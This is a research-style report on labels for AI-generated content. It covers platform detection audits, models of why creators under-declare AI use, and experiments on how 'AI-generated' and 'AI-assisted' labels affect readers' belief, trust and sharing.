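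The researchers judged that no automatic tool could reliably detect the range of material they found, much of it blurry or mixed with ordinary footage. Two people therefore classified each post independently, without seeing its labels or hashtags. They disagreed on about 10% of an initial sample and about 4% of later posts, and settled the disagreements by discussion. A fake that fooled both of them would count as genuine. Such fakes are probably less likely than others to carry a label, so the audit may understate how often fakes go unlabelled.

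About a quarter of the TikTok results contained synthetic imagery. In the first of two collections, 58% of that material had no disclosure, whether an official label or a creator's hashtag or description. This share probably did not improve in the second collection, ten days later. The researchers report 41% for that collection, but their figures by country are about 38% for Spain, 55% for Germany and 77% for Poland, which average about 59% when weighted by the number of synthetic posts in each country.

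On Instagram the researchers found 13 posts with synthetic imagery, three of which were labeled. That sample is too small for a reliable percentage. Meta also did not require creators to label still images at the time.

Of the TikTok videos made entirely of synthetic imagery, 53% carried a label, compared with 17% of those that combined synthetic and ordinary footage. Platform software can't explain much of this gap, since creators had applied all but one of the official labels in the sample. Those who mixed footage may have thought that a few generated clips didn't count, or hoped that nobody would notice. The low rate for mixed videos is the most relevant finding for graded labels, because a middle category is supposed to describe such videos.

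Indicator tested the platforms with synthetic content that its staff had made. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images or videos on five platforms, and 169 of them (33%) received a correct label. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool. The second audit, in 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the items they received, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105 (14%). Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

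Whether an item got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device Indicator used to upload it and the platform. These were fairly easy cases, because the tools came from large companies that have promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no marks, and the platform would then have to rely on a detector or the person's honesty.

Neither group reported how often genuine posts carried an AI label, so the audits cannot be used to calculate what share of the labels on these platforms are wrong.

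### A worked example with 1,000 posts

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a middle category. Suppose people upload 1,000 posts, of which 700 are human work, 200 are AI-assisted and 100 are AI-generated. A platform first uses a binary tag for any substantial use of AI. Its software wrongly tags 5% of the human posts, which is 35. It catches all the AI-generated posts but misses 30 of the AI-assisted ones, because those look the most like human work. That makes 65 errors in total. The platform applied 305 tags, and 35 of them (11%) are wrong.

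The platform then splits the tag into "assisted" and "generated". Suppose its software is as good as before at telling human posts from the rest, and the 35 human posts it wrongly flags are all labelled "assisted", the class closer to human. It now also has to tell assisted posts from generated ones, and gets 15% of each group wrong.

| What the post really is | Number of posts | No label | "Assisted" | "Generated" |
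|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 700 | 665 | 35 | 0 |
| AI-assisted | 200 | 30 | 140 | 30 |
| AI-generated | 100 | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 695 | 190 | 115 |

The new boundary adds 45 errors, raising the total from 65 to 110. Of the 190 "assisted" labels, 50 (26%) are wrong. The "assisted" class does badly because it lies between the other two, so posts can be mislabelled across either boundary. The 50 wrong labels are on 35 human posts and 15 generated ones, and another 60 posts that should be labelled "assisted" get one of the other two labels.

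How often a label is wrong depends as much on the mix of posts as on the software's error rates. If 900 of the 1,000 posts were human, 60 assisted and 40 generated, the same software would label 93 posts "assisted", of which 45 would be human, 6 generated and 42 actually assisted. About 55% of the "assisted" labels would then be wrong, compared with 33% of the binary tags on the same posts. On a platform where most people post their own work, a middle label could therefore be wrong more often than right even though the software correctly classifies 95% of human posts.

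Counting errors this way is somewhat unfair to the three-class scheme, because the binary tag avoids some mistakes by being less specific. In the first version of the example, 170 of the 305 binary tags are on assisted posts. These are correct if "AI" means that AI took part. If readers think it means that AI made the whole post, those 170 tags mislead them, and so do the 35 on human posts. In that case, 67% of the binary tags give a false impression, compared with 26% of the "generated" labels in the three-class scheme. Which scheme is more accurate therefore depends partly on how people read the binary tag.

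The example also assumes that mistakes between "assisted" and "generated" are equally likely in both directions. That may be roughly true of a detector, but creators who choose the label themselves have more to gain from "assisted", so most of their errors will probably be generated content labelled as assisted.

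## Why creators under-declare and middle categories lose meaning

Creators who used AI heavily have a reason to label their work "AI-assisted" rather than "AI-generated", or to declare nothing, because people often think less of a work and its maker once they know AI was used. The resulting loss of trust, audience or sales is called the disclosure penalty.

### The disclosure penalty

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, people trusted others less if they admitted to using AI. For example, Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less if they disclosed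 using AI.

Schilke and Reimann also tested gentler disclosures, in which people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust still fell, so mild wording does not remove the penalty, but it might reduce it. For graded labels, whether it does is the more important question.

Their explanation is that AI use makes work seem less legitimate, because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking. In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann divide legitimacy into three judgements: whether the person works in the usual way, is committed to the job, and produces a result that reflects their own judgement. In their example, a manager who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates may work faster and more objectively, but her colleagues may feel that she has skipped work she should have done herself. If this explanation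 is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal, though they say it is unclear whether that will happen.

Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure could make people comply with a strictly enforced mandatory disclosure policy. Reimann advised organisations to expect a loss of trust whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. An individual can still do better by staying silent. If a designer would lose 20% of her clients' trust by disclosing and, say, 40% by being exposed, she loses less on average by staying silent when the chance of exposure is below one in two.

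Disclosing AI use can also reduce the money creators raise. Kickstarter, a site where people pledge funds to creative projects, has required creators to explain their AI use since August 2023. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) compared AI projects with other projects before and after the rule. They estimate that the rule cut the funds raised by AI projects by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. Anything else that turned backers against AI projects at about the same time would inflate these estimates. The losses were larger for projects that declared heavier AI use and smaller for those with more explicit statements.

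People do not always penalize disclosed AI use. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when they knew how much of the text came from a language model. Those who didn't know focused on looking for signs of AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the experiments showing a penalty used American, Dutch and British participants, and that disclosure in advertising had both positive and negative effects.

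### A model of the decision to declare

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) formally model this decision in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* Each creator makes one piece of content, by hand or with AI, and can declare or conceal any AI use. The platform runs a detector and penalises any undeclared AI use it catches. The model sets the value of human-made content at 1, which the examples below treat as $100 of revenue.

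| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value of AI-made content before any label | 1 ($100) |
| c | Cost of making the content by hand | 0.5 ($50) |
| δ | Fraction of that cost that remains if AI does the work | 0.4 (so $20) |
| r | Platform's share of the revenue | 0.3 |
| f | Fraction of the value that viewers still see in content labelled as AI | 0.7 |
| k | Further fraction that remains if the platform catches undeclared AI use | 0.8 |
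| β | Chance that the detector classifies content correctly | 0.6 |
| p | Penalty for undeclared AI use that the platform catches | 0 |

Both f and k are multipliers, so a lower number means a harsher reaction. The value of f differs between creators. It might be close to 1 for someone who makes abstract animations and close to 0 for a war photographer. The creator's profit from each choice is:

- **By hand:** (1 − r) − c, or $20 in the example.
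- **AI, declared:** (1 − r)fv − δc, or $29.
- **AI, undeclared:** (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc, or about $31.50.

The last formula averages two outcomes. The platform catches the creator 60% of the time, and the content is then worth $56 (0.7 × 0.8 × $100). Otherwise it passes as human-made and is worth $100. Concealing is worth slightly more than disclosing here, but a penalty of a little over $6 would reverse the result.

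Setting the last two profits equal gives the lowest f at which a creator who uses AI would declare it:

f₂ = [(1 − β)v − βp] / [v(1 − βk)]

With the example's numbers, f₂ is 0.77, so only creators whose viewers still see at least 77% of the value after reading the label have a reason to declare AI use honestly. A $20 penalty lowers f₂ to 0.54, and also raising β to 0.8 lowers it to 0.11. If the platform catches only 30% of undeclared AI use, f₂ is 0.84 even with the $20 penalty. Wu and colleagues assume a detector that is right more than half the time, but this comparison doesn't depend on that assumption. In Indicator's 2026 audit, TikTok labelled only about a third of the test posts.

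If a 20% loss of trust meant a 20% loss of revenue, f would be 0.8, and a creator would declare her AI use with the example's detector but conceal it with one that catches 30%. At the 39.8% loss estimated for Kickstarter, f would be about 0.6, and she would conceal it with either detector unless there were a penalty.

The platform earns a share of revenue, so it cares about the total value viewers see and not about creators' costs. The model assumes that creators' values of f are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example, the platform's best penalty is about $17, just enough to stop all concealment. Creators with f below 0.57 then work by hand, and the rest use AI and declare it. Compared with relying on the detector alone, average revenue per creator rises from about $85 to $91, while creators' average profit falls from about $31 to $26. Wu and colleagues prove that creators as a group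 always lose from the requirement.

In the model, a platform gains from requiring disclosure only if AI content is moderately valuable and its cost savings are moderate. Once AI content is good enough, labels mostly reduce the value of content the platform wants people to watch, so it prefers not to require them. The model therefore predicts that platforms will lose interest in enforcement as AI improves. Meta's tighter rules of December 2026 don't fit that prediction, though Meta also has to consider regulators, which the model leaves out.

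The model's results depend on two other assumptions. The first is that unlabelled AI content keeps its full value if the detector misses it, which would be wrong if viewers became suspicious of everything. The second is that the platform clears every human-made work its detector flags, with no loss to the creator, which is easier on creators than the appeals photographers have faced.

### How the middle step fills up

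The creators in Wu and colleagues' study can only use or avoid a single label. On a graded scale, creators who use AI heavily can also declare a lower level of use, which is attractive if people judge the middle level less harshly than the top one.

There is some evidence that declaring heavier AI use brings larger penalties, including the larger losses on Kickstarter and lower ratings from AI reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the statement of how AI had been used. Six AI systems then reviewed the versions. None gave significantly lower ratings when the statement declared AI help with writing, code or research than when it declared no AI use. All six gave lower average ratings when it said that AI had done all the work, and three gave significantly lower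 ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. Authors who want a good review from such a system therefore have an incentive to describe an agent's work as help.

The usual vocabulary makes under-declaring easy. Leysen and colleagues read 160 real statements and found that most said AI had "assisted" or "helped", words that fit any share of the work. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) describes authors who satisfy disclosure rules with deliberately vague statements, and others who come to see an early dialogue with a chatbot as scaffolding that their later revisions replaced. The latter may sincerely believe that their work belongs in a lower category. Little stops authors from under-declaring on purpose, either. Researchers who took part in the design sessions for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often saw AI disclosure as an "honour"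 system, because nobody verifies the statements.

Suppose 100 creators use AI, 40 of them lightly and 60 heavily. The light users truthfully choose the middle label, "AI-assisted", and half of the heavy users choose it too. Of the 70 works with that label, 30 (43%) are then heavily AI-made. If viewers would value a work at $90 when they knew the AI use was light and at $50 when they knew it was heavy, the average work labelled "AI-assisted" is worth about $73. Viewers who know this are right to discount the label, and each light user loses about $17 despite declaring honestly.

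The heavy users who declared honestly now have a reason to switch, because "AI-assisted" brings $73 and "AI-generated" brings $50. If nobody checks, all 60 switch and the value of the "AI-assisted" label falls to $66, the same as a single tag covering all 100 works. The scale still has two steps, but viewers learn no more from it than from a binary tag.

Checking can prevent this. Suppose the platform always detects AI use but only sometimes detects that the use was heavy. When it detects heavy use, it relabels the work "AI-generated", the creator's loss of credibility reduces the work's value to $40, and she pays a penalty. Each heavy user declares "AI-assisted" if doing so earns more than $50 on average. The table shows how many heavy users do so, and the share of "AI-assisted" labels left after checking that are on heavily AI-made work.

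| Chance of catching a heavy user | No penalty | $20 penalty | $50 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60 users; 56% | 60 users; 56% | 60 users; 56% |
| 30% | 60 users; 51% | 60 users; 51% | 32 users; 36% |
| 60% | 60 users; 38% | None; 0% | None; 0% |

A $20 penalty has no effect on declarations if the platform catches 30% of heavy users, but it stops all false declarations if the platform catches 60%. At 15%, about the rate at which Instagram labelled Indicator's test posts, the penalty would have to reach about $90 before any heavy user had a reason to declare honestly. A penalty that large would be hard to justify if the detector also flags light users by mistake.

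The table optimistically assumes that everyone declares something. A light user can also say nothing and hope to get the full $100, and her use of AI is probably the hardest to detect. If 20 of the 40 light users did this while all the heavy users declared "AI-assisted", the label's value would fall to $60, giving the remaining light users even more reason to abandon the label. Some readers may not reward light use at all. *AI;DR* (Furze, 2026), a commentary by an author who works extensively with AI, describes readers who stop at the first sign of AI and so judge careful hybrid writers the same way as people who paste in a chatbot's output.

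It is hard to tell how much under-declaration has inflated real categories, because nobody knows how much AI the creators actually used. Leysen and colleagues classed 135 of the 160 ICLR statements as describing help with writing, code or research, and only 24 as describing largely independent work by AI. That could reflect under-declaration, or most authors may really have used AI only for help. The researchers also assigned vague statements to the lowest level that fit the wording, which makes the lower levels larger. Outside conferences that require a statement, failing to disclose AI use at all seems to be the bigger problem. Leysen and colleagues cite a count from journals in early 2025 that found about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

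### Coarse grading

If fine scales invite false declarations, a coarser one might work better. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) makes a related economic argument about product certification. It argues that organisations that measure quality precisely often publish only a pass because this persuades more firms to apply, and buyers can learn more from a rough grade on many products than from exact scores on a few.

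For example, suppose products are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, only the makers know the exact figures, and certification costs a maker the equivalent of 40 points. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only makers of products above 80 apply. A product at 80 is worth 40 points after the cost, the same as the average quality buyers assume for uncertified products. If the certifier instead sets a pass mark at 50, buyers assume that certified products average 75 and the rest 25. This 50-point difference exceeds the cost, so makers of all products above 50 apply. Buyers' typical error about quality (the root mean square) is about 14 points with the pass mark, compared with 21 with exact scores. In this example, a mixed scheme with a plain pass for products between 40 and 80 and exact scores above that reduces the error to about 10 points.

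Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that publishing every exact score is never the most informative policy if certification is voluntary and costs the applicant something. The argument doesn't apply to mandatory labels, because no one has to be persuaded to apply. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels they checked, only five gave fine-grained or exact grades, while all five mandatory ones did.

The participation argument is reversed for AI labels, because firms seek environmental labels while creators avoid AI labels. A pass attracts middling products by grouping them with better ones, but a single AI tag groups light users with heavy users. In the example of 100 creators, the single tag would be worth $66 to everyone, which costs each light user $24 and gives each heavy user $16. It therefore discourages light users from declaring, though their declarations would do most to make the label fair.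 If participation were the only concern, light users should have their own category.

But Harbaugh and Rasmusen also assume that the certifier measures quality perfectly, whereas usually nobody measures a creator's AI use. A separate category for light use attracts light users only as long as heavy users stay out of it. The theory gives no reason for a mandatory label to be coarse, but the EU's required labels may be coarse because a government can force people to declare details but cannot easily check them.

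The theory carries over much better to marks of human work, such as the Authors Guild's certification, because authors want those. A pass/fail mark that tolerates minor uses of AI can attract careful authors who wouldn't want to print an exact account of their AI use on the cover. The mark still depends on someone checking and on how strict the standard is. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate if sellers choose the test, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard. If authors could choose among several competing "human-made" marks, the most popular one might well be too lenient.

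### When readers and writers think disclosure is necessary

People can also under-declare because they sincerely think there is nothing to declare. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 American adults a description of an imaginary piece of writing done with AI. Participants took the position of either its reader or its writer and answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. The odds of a yes were 79.7% lower for writers than for readers. If 75% of readers thought disclosure necessary in some case, that gap would mean only about 38% of writers did.

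That figure is a statistical model's estimate, and it applies only to cases where the writer could not have produced the text alone, put in little effort, gave the AI little direction and used little of its text directly. In the model, the gap between readers and writers depends on how the writer used the AI. If the writer directed the AI closely and nothing else changed, the model predicts that readers and writers would agree almost completely.

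Most of the disagreement is about work in which the AI took the lead. Readers thought disclosure much more necessary in those cases, while writers thought it slightly less necessary. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may take credit for a good result and underestimate the AI's part in it, or may no longer notice AI built into their writing software. On a graded scale, this would have much the same effect as deliberate under-declaration, because the writers who most need to choose a high level are the least likely to see why.

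Readers and writers agreed more about other features. Both were more likely to want disclosure if the writer could not have done the work without AI or had used its text with few changes. Neither the writer's effort nor the purpose of the text (a job application, tutorial or short story) made a significant difference. These judgements were about hypothetical cases, and people with a real deadline and byline may expect less disclosure of themselves.

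*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) compares what researchers say computer science authors should declare with what authors do declare. The 109 researchers surveyed rated 21 uses of AI from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. Ratings rose by about half a point if the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by almost as much if a person did most of it.

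The two researchers then analysed 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences, using a language model they had checked against human readers. At ICLR 2026, 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Authors mostly declared the use that their colleagues cared least about. This must be partly because far more people use AI to polish prose than to make datasets, so the gap doesn't show how much authors concealed. But one three-paragraph statement, which limits the AI's role to polishing the language, appeared word for word in 95 unrelated submissions. Some of those authors may have used AI only in that way, but a copied statement is poor evidence that they did.

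Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template in which authors name the important tasks they used AI for and those they did not. This would make under-declaring harder, because an author hiding that a chatbot had supplied her central hypothesis would have to state falsely that AI had not proposed it.

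## What readers infer from an AI label, and what it does to belief and sharing

Miotto and Helberger warn that people may take a plain "AI-generated" label to mean that AI did everything, and in experiments this seems to be largely right. The label usually has a small effect on what readers believe and an even smaller effect on what they say they would share.

### The inference of full automation

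Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed almost 2,000 Americans 16 news stories laid out as Facebook posts. Half the stories were true and half were false. Each story had two headlines, one written by a human and one by ChatGPT, so the researchers could vary the real author and the label separately. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy on a six-point scale, and the rest rated how likely they would be to share them.

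The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the accuracy ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.17 points. It lowered the ratings of human-written headlines by about as much (0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison). The effect was similar for true and false stories, so participants were reacting to the label rather than the text. Without labels, they rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

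A "false" label lowered the accuracy ratings of false headlines by 0.56 points, about three times as much as an "AI-generated" label did. For comparison, participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. The "AI-generated" label makes people somewhat more doubtful, but they evidently don't treat it as a synonym for "false".

The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested why. Four groups saw the same label on the same AI-written headlines, and three of them first read a definition of the label. The table compares each group with a fifth group that saw no labels.

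| Definition of "AI-generated" that participants read | Effect of the label on ratings |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |
| A journalist chose the topic, and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | No significant effect |
| A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant effect |

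People given no definition of the AI label reacted much like people who believed that AI had done everything. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise.

This is probably right about the writing, but it may overstate what readers imagine. When asked directly what the label meant, participants agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale). They agreed nearly as much that AI had done less, such as writing a first draft, and tended to disagree that it had chosen the topic (3.29). They seem to have pictured an AI writer working for a human editor. The effects are also small, so the match between the first two rows of the table is fairly imprecise.

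The third row is the most relevant to the flood writer, since a chatbot drafted her article from her plan. Readers who had that definition in mind might not rate her work any lower. However, Altay and Gilardi quizzed participants on the definition and then repeated it before showing any headlines. A platform can't do that, and Instagram users hardly ever open the notes behind the app's labels.

### Intermediate wording

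If a definition can remove the discount, a better-chosen word on the label might too, without readers having to study anything. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested this with 505 Americans, who each read 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as treating a practice as right because it is traditional. The researchers told one group that the comments came from a human, a second that they came from AI, a third that they came from a human with AI assistance and a fourth that they came from AI with human assistance. They told a fifth group nothing about the source. People had in fact written all the comments with some help from AI.

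The table gives average ratings on five-point scales.

| Stated source | Logic of sound comments | Logic of flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| Not stated | 3.87 | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The stated source made no significant difference to how participants rated sound comments. They rated flawed comments about 0.8 points higher if they thought a person had led the writing, and it hardly mattered whether the lead writer, human or AI, had help from the other. They described "human with AI assistance" as human ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" as AI ideas that people had refined. When participants judged arguments, the four labels therefore fell into two groups, depending on whose ideas they thought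 they were reading. Labels with finer gradations might not convey much more, although trust in the commenter fell a little more gradually.

The favourable labels also made people worse at the task. Participants who believed that a person had led the writing finished about three minutes sooner and missed more of the bad reasoning. A label that understates AI use could therefore make readers less careful, as well as sparing its creator a penalty.

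*Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), published in *Journalism*, compared three shorter terms. Each of 415 American adults read a 120-word story about a fashion trend, presented as either a Reuters report or a company's blog post. One of the terms appeared beside the headline, with a footnote explaining it. Message credibility averaged 5.03 on a seven-point scale for "AI-influenced", 4.41 for "AI-assisted" and 3.85 for "AI-generated". The term did not significantly change how credible people found the publisher, and they trusted Reuters more than the blog whichever term they saw.

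This gap of more than a point is far larger than anything Altay and Gilardi found, and two features of the design help to explain it. The researchers excluded 85 of their 500 recruits for misremembering the label or the format, so the results describe people who noticed the label. The single story was also short and unremarkable, so participants had little else to judge. Because the experiment had no unlabelled version, it can't establish whether "AI-influenced" made the story less credible.

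The ranking also gives publishers a reason to prefer "influenced", the vaguest of the three terms, which could then lose its meaning in the same way as "AI-assisted".

Other experiments found that the choice of term made little or no difference. According to the *Journalism* article, Gilardi and colleagues (2024) found that persuasion, perceived accuracy and engagement did not differ between "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and human-written news. Long (2025) found that admitting AI use made health messages less credible, but that "generated" and "edited" reduced credibility equally. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, neither an AI byline nor a joint AI and human byline significantly changed credibility compared with a human one.

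In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) asked 683 people to judge news with disclosures that named different tasks AI had done. Every disclosure made the news seem less trustworthy, some more than others.

One plausible explanation is that readers distinguish between terms only if they know what the terms mean. The *Journalism* experiment supplied a footnote, and Altay and Gilardi a definition. Nahar and colleagues introduced the source before participants read anything, and "human with AI assistance" also makes clear who was in charge. Changing only "generated" to "edited" does much less to help readers picture a different process. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, and the experiments also differed in subject, length and sample.

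### Perceived accuracy

Most of these experiments used volunteers from online panels, who may know more about AI than other people. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) avoided this problem by surveying 3,861 British adults from a panel that recruits people at randomly selected addresses. Participants read an article about universal basic income, styled as a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

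The table shows the effects of AI labels in this survey and in Altay and Gilardi's experiments as a percentage of each rating scale's range.

| Outcome | Experiment | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | Wang and colleagues | −4.1% |
| | Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | −4.2% |
| | Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | −2.4% |
| Interest in learning more | Wang and colleagues | −3.2% |
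| Willingness to share | Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | −2.4%, not significant |
| | Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | −2.0%, not significant |
| Support for the policy | Wang and colleagues | −0.6%, not significant |

On the same basis, Altay and Gilardi's "false" label lowered perceived accuracy by 11.6% and willingness to share by 10.4%.

The two experiments found fairly consistent, modest drops in perceived accuracy, even though one used headlines and the other a full article. An individual reader might not notice the effect. Wang and colleagues also found no increase in general concern about online misinformation, so the label did not seem to make people more suspicious of other content.

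Before the article, half of the British participants read a short text about generative AI and its growing use in news. The text weakened the label's effect, which the researchers had expected it to strengthen. Their estimates imply that the label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.24 points on a five-point scale among people who had not read the text, and by about 0.08 among those who had. They suggest that the text made AI seem more normal. It may also have changed what participants took the label to mean, because it described news organisations using AI "to help produce" reports, which is close to the milder definitions under which Altay and Gilardi found no drop in ratings.

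A label that makes content seem less accurate is useful if the content is false and harmful if it is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested both cases in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU social media posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated pictures, and asked them whether they believed the claims. The labels on AI pictures did not distinguish honest illustrations from fabricated scenes. Participants believed both true and false claims less if the accompanying AI picture was labelled.

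An experiment in China found that a red warning of AI detection lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but raised the credibility of misleading ones. The 433 participants rated eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. ChatGPT had written all eight, four accurate and four misleading, and the survey software attached the warning at random.

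The first half of this result agrees with the other research, but the second half conflicts with it and rests on four false posts in one country, where attitudes to AI are relatively favourable. Perhaps the warning made people less certain, which lowered high ratings and raised low ones. If other researchers replicate the finding, it would be a serious objection to labelling health information by its origin.

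### Persuasion

People often prefer human writing, so an AI label might make an argument less convincing. But they may also associate AI with expertise, in which case a label might make the argument more convincing, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI generated content may not change its persuasiveness*.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, including geoengineering and salaries for college athletes, and measured their support for the policy before and after. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages changed people's views by almost 10 points whatever the label, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated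 label on political messages*. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief alone doesn't explain the result.

The AI label in this experiment described the model as an expert, which could have offset some distrust. A plain "AI-generated" tag might therefore have a slightly larger effect. But Wang and colleagues used a plain statement that named ChatGPT, and support for basic income did not change in that study either.

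A label can lower an article's perceived accuracy without making the article less persuasive. Wang and colleagues suggest that views on policy are too stable for one label to move them, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the messages in the American experiment changed people's views quite easily. Perhaps readers can weigh an argument for themselves but have little except the source to go on when they judge a bare factual claim. If so, labels would offer some protection against invented facts but little against AI-written advocacy.

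### Process labels, harm labels and sharing

The distinction between process labels and harm labels matters most for sharing. Wittenberg and colleagues tested it in two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post or engage with it in other ways, then did an unrelated task before rating their belief in its claim.

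All the labels reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. A reduction of 0.14 would move an average viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th.

In the second experiment, a label saying that an image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move the average viewer to about the 37th percentile of belief. Each piece of information also reduced belief on its own, and there was no sign that either strengthened the other's effect.

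The process labels had very little effect on sharing. "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither effect was statistically significant. The three labels in the first experiment that did not mention AI, including "manipulated" and "false", all made people less willing to share the post, "like" it or look for more information. A platform that wants fewer people to pass on a fabricated flood photograph should probably warn them that it is misleading. A process label roughly achieves the aim of informing people without discouraging them from sharing, although it still makes them believe the post somewhat less.

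Some results suggest that people draw conclusions about truth from process labels anyway. On average, participants said that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, even labels that described only how the image was made. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, about 60% of participants predicted that AI labels would make them less willing to share headlines, but the measured effect was too small to distinguish from zero. People seem to overestimate how much the labels influence them.

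*Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten label designs, which varied in wording tone, colour, position and level of detail, with 911 participants. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had made or edited the content, and the design affected how much they trusted the label. Labelling did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share the posts.

However, Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes research that did find a loss of engagement, and suggests that AI use is most damaging for content that depends on authenticity or emotional value. That is plausible, because people engage with a misleading news image and a personal post for different reasons. A picture of a politician may still interest people who learn that AI made it, whereas a holiday photograph or a tribute to a friend might lose most of its point.

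Nearly all the figures above come from survey questions about what people would do. Few people share news, so a label has little room to reduce sharing. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the typical answer was already "unlikely to share". Survey participants also look at posts more carefully than people scrolling through a feed, but some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants still said they had missed the label at first.

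### Unlabelled content

Labels may also change how people see unlabelled content. Readers who know that a platform labels AI images may assume that an unlabelled image is real, an effect called implied authenticity.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed Instagram-style posts to 877 people in Germany. Seeing AI labels on some images made unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic. This effect was about one-fifth as large as the drop in perceived authenticity for the labelled images.

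Altay and Gilardi looked for a similar effect on headlines and found nothing significant, but their experiments were probably too small to detect it. In the second experiment, the label lowered ratings by about 0.1 points, so a spillover one-fifth as large would be 0.02. Their estimate was 0.04, with a margin of error of nearly 0.08, which is compatible with both the German result and no effect.

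An effect of this size could still matter if most synthetic images have no label. Suppose a label makes a synthetic image seem 5 units less authentic, and labels on other images make each unlabelled synthetic image seem 1 unit more authentic. If a platform labels 50 of 100 synthetic images, their total perceived authenticity falls by 250 units and rises by 50, so people are less deceived on balance. If it labels only 10, the total falls by 50 and rises by 90, so labelling makes the synthetic images seem more authentic overall. The two effects cancel when the platform labels one in six synthetic images.

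In Indicator's 2026 audit, Instagram fell just below that line and TikTok above it. The calculation is rough, because the spillover probably depends on how many labels people see and how complete they think the labelling is. But it suggests that a platform that labels very little may do better to improve its coverage before advertising its labels as reliable.

It is good if readers become more confident that genuine photographs are authentic, but a genuine photograph can accompany a false claim. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw AI labels on other posts were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. For example, an old photograph of a real flood, presented as yesterday's, needs no AI label and could gain credibility from the labels around it. More detailed process labels on the AI pictures would not obviously prevent this, since the misleading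 post would still have no label.

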